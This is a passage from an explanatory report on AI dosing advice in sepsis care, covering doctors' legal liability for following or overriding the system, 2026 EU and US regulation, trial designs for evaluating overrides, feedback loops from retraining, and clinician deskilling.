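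| AI's advice and doctor's response | US public, 2021 study | US public, 2026 study | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The 2026 paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

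Every group judged a doctor most harshly for rejecting advice to give the standard dose. But the woman's doctor has been advised to give a nonstandard dose, and the last two rows show that the penalty for rejecting such advice is small or absent. Americans in the first study rated accepting the nonstandard dose about half a point higher than rejecting it. In the newer study, no group's ratings of the two choices differed significantly, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than half a standard deviation. A doctor who fears a lawsuit therefore has much less reason to follow advice to give a startling dose than the radiology results suggest.

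One written cancer case can't show how a jury would treat a sepsis death after days of expert testimony. Both studies also assumed that harm had occurred. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is confident the advice will hurt the patient should weigh that harm more heavily than any legal protection from following the advice.

Tacconelli and colleagues also told participants that the doctor's decision had caused the patient's decline, which a real family would have to prove. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients survive on the doctor's noradrenaline dose, that 60 would survive on the system's, and that the system's higher dose would kill nobody who would have lived on the lower one. The system's dose would then have saved ten of the 50 who die after an override, so the chance that the override caused any one of those deaths is 20%. Courts usually require more than 50%. Wei and colleagues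 note that France, Italy and many American states compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery, so a family there might still receive something. If the system's higher dose had visibly stopped the woman's heart, causation would be much easier to prove. Doctors may therefore have more legal reason to fear following the AI than overriding it when it recommends an unusual dose.

### The Oracle and the AI Colleague

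Wei and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for systems that give no reasons. Their model compares the opaque "Oracle" with an "AI Colleague" that explains its conclusions as fully as another doctor would. L is the full cost of being held liable, and s is the share of it that falls on a doctor who followed wrong advice from the Oracle. (They use a different symbol for the shared cost.) The doctor's liability is then:

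| Doctor's choice | Oracle right | Oracle wrong | AI Colleague right | AI Colleague wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0 | sL | 0 | L |
| Reject | L | 0 | L | 0 |

The difference arises when the doctor follows wrong advice. The Oracle gave the doctor no reasoning to examine, so a lawyer would struggle to show that a careful doctor would have noticed the error. The doctor can also point out that an approved system reached the same conclusion, or argue that the product was defective and the manufacturer should pay. With the AI Colleague, the doctor could read the faulty reasoning and should have spotted the error.

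If the Oracle is right with probability p, following it costs the doctor (1 − p) × sL on average and rejecting it costs pL. Following is cheaper whenever:

p > s ÷ (1 + s)

If the doctor bears full liability for following wrong advice, the Oracle must be right more than half the time for the doctor to gain by following it. Halving that liability gives the earlier threshold of one-third, and if the doctor bears only a tenth, 9% is enough. A doctor who fears lawsuits therefore gains by following even a mediocre system. Wei and colleagues regard this as a new form of defensive medicine, in which doctors choose tests or treatments to avoid lawsuits rather than to help patients.

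The model is more convincing if p is the chance that the AI is right when it and the doctor disagree. Suppose the doctor is right for 80% of patients and the AI for 60%, with independent errors on yes-or-no questions. The AI is then right in only 27% of disagreements. If the doctor would bear a quarter of the cost of following wrong advice, following the AI is legally safer whenever p is above 20%. The doctor would therefore be legally safer following the AI here, even though the doctor's own choice would be better for the patient in nearly three out of four disagreements.

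The assumption that a doctor who rejects correct advice always bears full liability is weak. It fits the radiology experiments fairly well but fits the chemotherapy experiments badly, because people in those experiments judged rejecting a nonstandard dose about as leniently as accepting it.

Wei and colleagues expect explanations to restore independent judgement. Under their assumptions, a doctor with a fully explainable system does better by assessing each recommendation than by always agreeing, even if the doctor is only slightly more than half as diligent as a perfect one. But their formula assumes that such doctors rarely reject good advice. If the system is right 90% of the time and the doctor's diligence is 0.7 on their scale, the doctor rejects just 3% of its correct recommendations. The Imperial doctors, who had explanations on screen, stopped 29% of the safe doses. If those doses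 count as correct advice, then at that rate, out of every 100 recommendations, a doctor would stop about 26 good ones to catch eight bad ones. Always agreeing would then be legally safer, even for a doctor who bore the full cost of every mistake.

Explanations also move liability from the manufacturer to the doctor. Wei and colleagues say that, for this reason, a manufacturer whose system is accurate enough for approval should care more about explainability than about further accuracy. They see the shift in liability as a benefit because it keeps doctors in charge. In experiments so far, however, explanations have often made people follow advice more without helping them spot errors, so doctors could take more of the blame for mistakes they are no better at catching.

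### The law in December 2026

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them. An overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These rules do not yet apply to medical devices. The 2026 amendments to the Act delayed them by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI devices that need outside assessment under EU device law, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). The amendments also limit some of the Act's requirements where device law already protects patients at least as well, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to settle the details.

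A right to override the system doesn't protect a doctor who overrides it wrongly or help a patient get compensation from the manufacturer. Wei and colleagues report only 547 product liability cases across 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016, partly because technical cases are expensive to bring. A new Product Liability Directive, due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly includes software and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This could give patients' lawyers less reason to sue the doctor instead of the manufacturer, but it could also strengthen the doctor's incentive to follow the system, because the manufacturer would pay more often.

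In the United States, the main question is whether the software counts as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians is exempt from device regulation only if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely mainly on them. A system that recommends noradrenaline doses without reasons would fail this condition. American law doesn't forbid such advice, but the system would be a device under the authority of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which would have to check it because the clinician couldn't. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA recommends that developers describe the software's inputs, logic and supporting data, and recognises that a clinician making an urgent decision may have no time for a review. National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New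 AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* warns hospitals that software producing treatment recommendations may need FDA clearance.

Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the FDA is considering a new framework for AI devices, and also describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death after the use of a heart screening tool. The software's developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Keeping the final say can thus make a doctor the easiest person to blame. States may spread responsibility more widely. Pitts and Hennessy (2026) say in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* that new California laws will make hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, accountable for how AI performs in patient care.

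The AMA wants more protection for doctors. In October 2026 it published a framework dividing liability among doctors, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA also opposes contract terms that shift vendors' legal costs to their customers. On 9 November the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy of seeking laws to protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or who reject its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA also wants doctors to be protected when an AI product injures a patient even though it was used as intended, and wants hospitals and insurers to be responsible if they required its use.

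These requests come from doctors' own lobby, and none is yet law. Adopting both protections would remove the distortion in the Oracle model, because neither following nor rejecting the advice would be legally safer. A law that protected only doctors who followed the AI would make the distortion worse, and one that protected only those who rejected it would encourage needless overrides. Broad protection would hurt injured patients if they had to prove a defect in an opaque product instead of a doctor's mistake. A narrower law could leave doctors liable for lapses that any careful colleague would have avoided, such as giving 0.75 micrograms without checking the height of the sensor.

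## Recording overrides and learning from them

A hospital needs to find out whether its doctors' overrides help, however freely it allows them. Suppose the 84-year-old woman's blood pressure sensor was in the right place, her doctor gave 0.09 micrograms of noradrenaline instead of the recommended 0.75, and she went home three weeks later. Her recovery doesn't show that the override saved her, because she might have recovered on the higher dose too, perhaps sooner.

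### The missing comparison

Nobody can see how the same patient would have done on the other dose. Counting outcomes over many overrides doesn't solve this, because clinicians tend to override the system for unusual patients.

Suppose doctors follow a system for 900 patients, of whom 162 die (18%), and override it for 100, of whom 30 die (30%). The death rate may be higher after overrides because those patients were sicker to begin with. If 40 of them would have died on the system's doses, the overrides saved ten lives, but if only 25 would have died, the overrides caused five extra deaths. The hospital's records would be the same in both cases. A low death rate after overrides wouldn't show that they helped, either, since doctors might override mostly for patients who were going to recover anyway.

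D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general problem of selective labels, in which the data for judging a new way of making decisions come from the old way. For example, a court learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if the judge grants bail. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that the problem is worse when the judge knew something that the records lack. Clinicians who override advice often know something unrecorded too, and, as with off-policy evaluation, no adjustment can correct for it.

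### What to record

A hospital can still collect the data that a fair comparison would need:

| Item | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The clinician's plan, entered before the advice appears | Identifying disagreement cases, and checking whether unaided plans get better or worse over the years |
| The recommendation, with the model's version and the inputs it used | Counting how often the system departs from clinicians, and tracing faults |
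| The action taken, as actual doses | Telling full overrides from partial ones |
| The reason for any override | Finding out which kinds of reason tend to be good ones |
| The outcome, including survival at 90 days and lasting disability | Comparing patients' results, once there is a fair group to compare them with |

The record should include cases where the clinician agreed with the system or deferred to it, because overrides alone can't show how much bad advice clinicians followed. Clinicians should also record their reasons before they know the outcome, so that hindsight doesn't influence them.

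A reason such as "sensor 20 cm too high" is useful straight away, because a colleague can confirm it and engineers can look for the same fault elsewhere. "The dose felt wrong" is less informative about one patient, but it deserves its own category, because a hospital has to count overrides based on unexplained suspicions separately to know whether to allow them.

### Estimating whether overrides help

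The cheapest method is expert review. Specialists read the case as it stood at the time, without the outcome, and say which of the two plans, labeled only A and B, they prefer. In the Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues used similar blinding for their main outcome. Two family physicians independently judged each possible treatment failure without knowing whether the clinical officer had the AI tool, and a third settled any disagreement that remained after discussion. The panel reviewing red alerts couldn't be blinded this way because it had to judge how officers had responded to the AI's advice.

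Reviewers may recognise a system's plan by its odd fluid volumes, though rounding the volumes in both plans would help disguise it. More seriously, reviewers judge by current practice, as doctors at the bedside do, so they can't tell whether an unfamiliar dose is better than the usual one.

A hospital could instead compare clinicians who override often with those who seldom do. Ostrovsky, Haran and Novack (2026) note that patients with the same condition have long received different care depending on which clinician they see. This is normally a fault, but it creates a natural experiment if the rota assigns patients to clinicians roughly at random. Suppose that frequent overriders reject the advice for 20% of their patients and have a mortality rate of 20.6%, while rare overriders reject it for 5% and have a rate of 20.0%. The 15 extra overrides per 100 patients are then associated with 0.6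 extra deaths, or four deaths per 100 extra overrides. Attributing those deaths to the overrides assumes that the two groups of clinicians are equally good at everything else. Distinguishing such a small difference from chance would also require about 70,000 patients in each group.

The best example of this approach comes from the courts. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large American city who could override an algorithm's advice to release or detain a defendant. Cases reached the judges almost at random. The researchers estimated that overrides raised the rate of missed court dates or rearrests by 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with letting the algorithm decide alone and release the same share of defendants. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better.

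The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, so counting overrides would not have told them apart. They seem to have differed in how they used private information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence on release. A doctor who has just lost a patient on a high dose of noradrenaline might react similarly. In medicine, Angelova and colleagues cite research on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, which found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from the guidelines.

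### Letting chance choose between two plans

The most reliable method is a randomised trial within the disagreement cases. The doctor enters a plan, the system shows a different one, and if both are acceptable, a computer picks one at random. The number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the death rates under the two plans, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall in mortality from 20% to 15%:

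n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 900

The trial therefore needs about 1,800 disagreement cases. If doctor and system disagree on 26% of patients, as in the earlier yes-or-no example, the hospitals must enrol about 7,000 patients. If only half the disagreements are suitable for random assignment, they must enrol about 14,000.

This design is still efficient. Suppose researchers instead gave the system to the doctors of half of all patients, and those doctors always followed it. The same benefit would lower overall mortality by only 1.3 points, because doctor and system agree on 74% of patients, whose treatment would not change. Detecting that difference would take about 29,000 patients. Deaths are common in sepsis but were so rare in Kenyan primary care that detecting a modest difference in deaths and similar events would have taken more than 100,000 patients, according to simulations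 Agweyu and colleagues report.

The trial shows which plan is better on average when the doctor's and the AI's plans differ, but doctors don't override every time they disagree. To test the overrides, researchers would also have to ask each doctor, after the doctor sees the advice and before the random choice, whether they would follow it. Researchers could then compare the two plans among patients whose doctors wanted to override. If doctors wanted to override in 40% of disagreements, this comparison would take about 17,000 patients.

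Such a trial would exclude the patient with the misplaced sensor, because the system's plan for her is unacceptable once the doctor knows about the fault. The trial would test only debatable overrides, so even a result that strongly favoured the system wouldn't justify forbidding an override based on a known fault.

### Whether such a trial is ethical

Research ethics usually allows chance to decide between two treatments if informed experts disagree about which is better, even when the patient's own doctor prefers one, as a doctor who disagrees with the system does. A choice between 0.09 and 0.18 micrograms could meet that standard, but one between 0.09 and 0.75 probably couldn't, at least until trials of smaller differences had gone well. Doctors would also need the right to withdraw a patient whose condition changed.

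Getting consent is harder. A Polish trial of AI in colonoscopy went ahead without individual consent, partly because the AI was an approved device in routine use. That justification would not apply to an unusual dose of noradrenaline. Agweyu and colleagues obtained written consent, but they excluded people who needed emergency stabilisation or were too mentally impaired to consent, so the 84-year-old woman would have been excluded on both grounds. A sepsis trial would have to use the rules for emergency research, which in many countries allow a relative to consent, or the patient to consent afterwards.

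The Kenyan trial had an independent safety board, which reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping. The researchers set no formal rule for stopping early if the tool proved effective, because it only advised clinicians. A trial that assigns doses should have such a rule, so that patients stop receiving the worse plan as soon as the evidence is clear.

Avoiding a trial also has a drawback, because the woman's dose already depends on which doctor is on duty, and without random assignment nobody learns from the difference.

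### Changing the policy with the results

Suppose the system's plan proves better for patients with complete fluid records, and the doctor's plan proves better for those with incomplete ones. The hospital could restrict overrides for patients with complete records by requiring the doctor to cite a specific fact or get a second doctor's agreement. For patients with incomplete records, it could loosen the rules and let doctors override the advice on their judgement alone.

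It should choose the groups before seeing the results. Among 20 groups in which the two plans were equally good, on average one would show a "significant" difference by chance. Each group also needs about 1,800 randomised cases of its own to detect the five-point difference.

Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy suits both the best and the worst decision-makers, which is a reason to set rules for individual doctors. But a hospital that ranked its doctors by deaths after overrides would mostly be rewarding luck. If a doctor overrides the system 30 times a year and expected mortality is 20%, the number of deaths could range from two to ten by chance alone.

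The results also go out of date. Agweyu and colleagues warn that their results apply only to one version of the model and one set of patients. Before installing an update, a hospital could run the new version on its stored cases and see where the recommendations change. If they change for 5% of patients, the old trial provides little evidence about those patients, and new testing should start with them. The hospital also needs to retest if its patients, equipment or standard treatments change, even if the software stays the same.

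### Retraining on records the system has shaped

Developers will want to update a system with the hospital's latest records. But once doctors follow the system, those records partly reflect its advice, and evidence of its mistakes can disappear.

Suppose the system recommends a high dose for a group of patients who would do better on the usual one. Of 1,000 such patients, doctors follow the advice for 950 ordinary ones and override it for the 50 sickest:

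| Patients | Dose given | Deaths | Mortality | Mortality on the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 ordinary | High | 228 | 24% | 20% (nobody sees this) |
| 50 sickest | Usual | 15 | 30% | 34% (nobody sees this) |

The high dose has caused 38 deaths among the ordinary patients. Yet the retrained system calculates 24% mortality on the high dose and 30% on the usual one, so it recommends the high dose with more confidence than before. If doctors had always followed its advice, the new records would contain no patients on the usual dose.

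The support for this argument is mostly theoretical. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses models that change the population they make predictions about and then learn only from the cases they accepted. In one example, the model's apparent error keeps shrinking as the model moves to one end of its range, so training on those cases moves it in the wrong direction. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that where people always make the same choice, a model's predictions about the alternative are guesses. It also suggests that a model could learn from experts' consistent decisions. That is riskier once the system is in use, since the experts may be consistent only because they all follow its advice.

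Hospitals can preserve some of the evidence by keeping the records from before the system arrived and marking which later decisions doctors made after seeing its advice. The best protection is to keep randomly assigning patients to the doctor's dose or the system's in a small share of the disagreements where both doses are acceptable, even after the main trial has ended. Developers could then test each new version on patients who received one dose or the other by chance.

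### Loss of skill

Working with AI may also make clinicians less skilled without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

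With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%. The AI therefore seemed to help when Budzyń and colleagues compared it with unaided work in the same months, but not with unaided work before the AI was introduced. A system can do better than clinicians on average partly because the clinicians have got worse.

The study can't establish that AI caused the decline. Total colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from waiting lists. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

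Later results are more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
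| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the results are still consistent with a fall to about 23%, so the two studies don't clearly contradict each other. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, since they tested doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days.

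A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), counts against that explanation. Half the examination rooms had AI, and detection in 2,356 colonoscopies without it did not decline over three years. But ordinary improvement with practice could have hidden a loss of skill over that time. Together, the studies make loss of skill a reasonable worry but not an established effect, and all of them concern spotting growths rather than choosing doses.

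If doctors' skill does decline, a veto saves fewer lives. In the earlier example with 5% unsafe advice, doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe doses, and the veto saved about 0.3 lives per 100 recommendations. If that 83% fell by a fifth, about as much as detection fell in Poland, and doctors still blocked as many safe doses, the veto would save 0.1 lives per 100. If they stopped fewer than 55% of the unsafe doses, the veto would cause more deaths than it prevented. Less skilled doctors would probably also choose worse replacement doses, which would reduce the benefit further.

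This decline could reinforce itself. As doctors lose skill, they make more bad overrides, and if the hospital responds to that record by narrowing their right to override, they get even less practice. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular work or simulation with the AI switched off. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians worried about losing their skills by relying too much on AI.

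For sepsis, doctors can practise without the system more safely in simulation, because switching off a system that had proved better would expose patients to worse care. Requiring doctors to record a plan before they see the advice also gives them some practice with every patient, and it documents their unaided decisions. If blinded reviewers rate those plans lower each year, the hospital's doctors may be getting worse at catching the system's mistakes.
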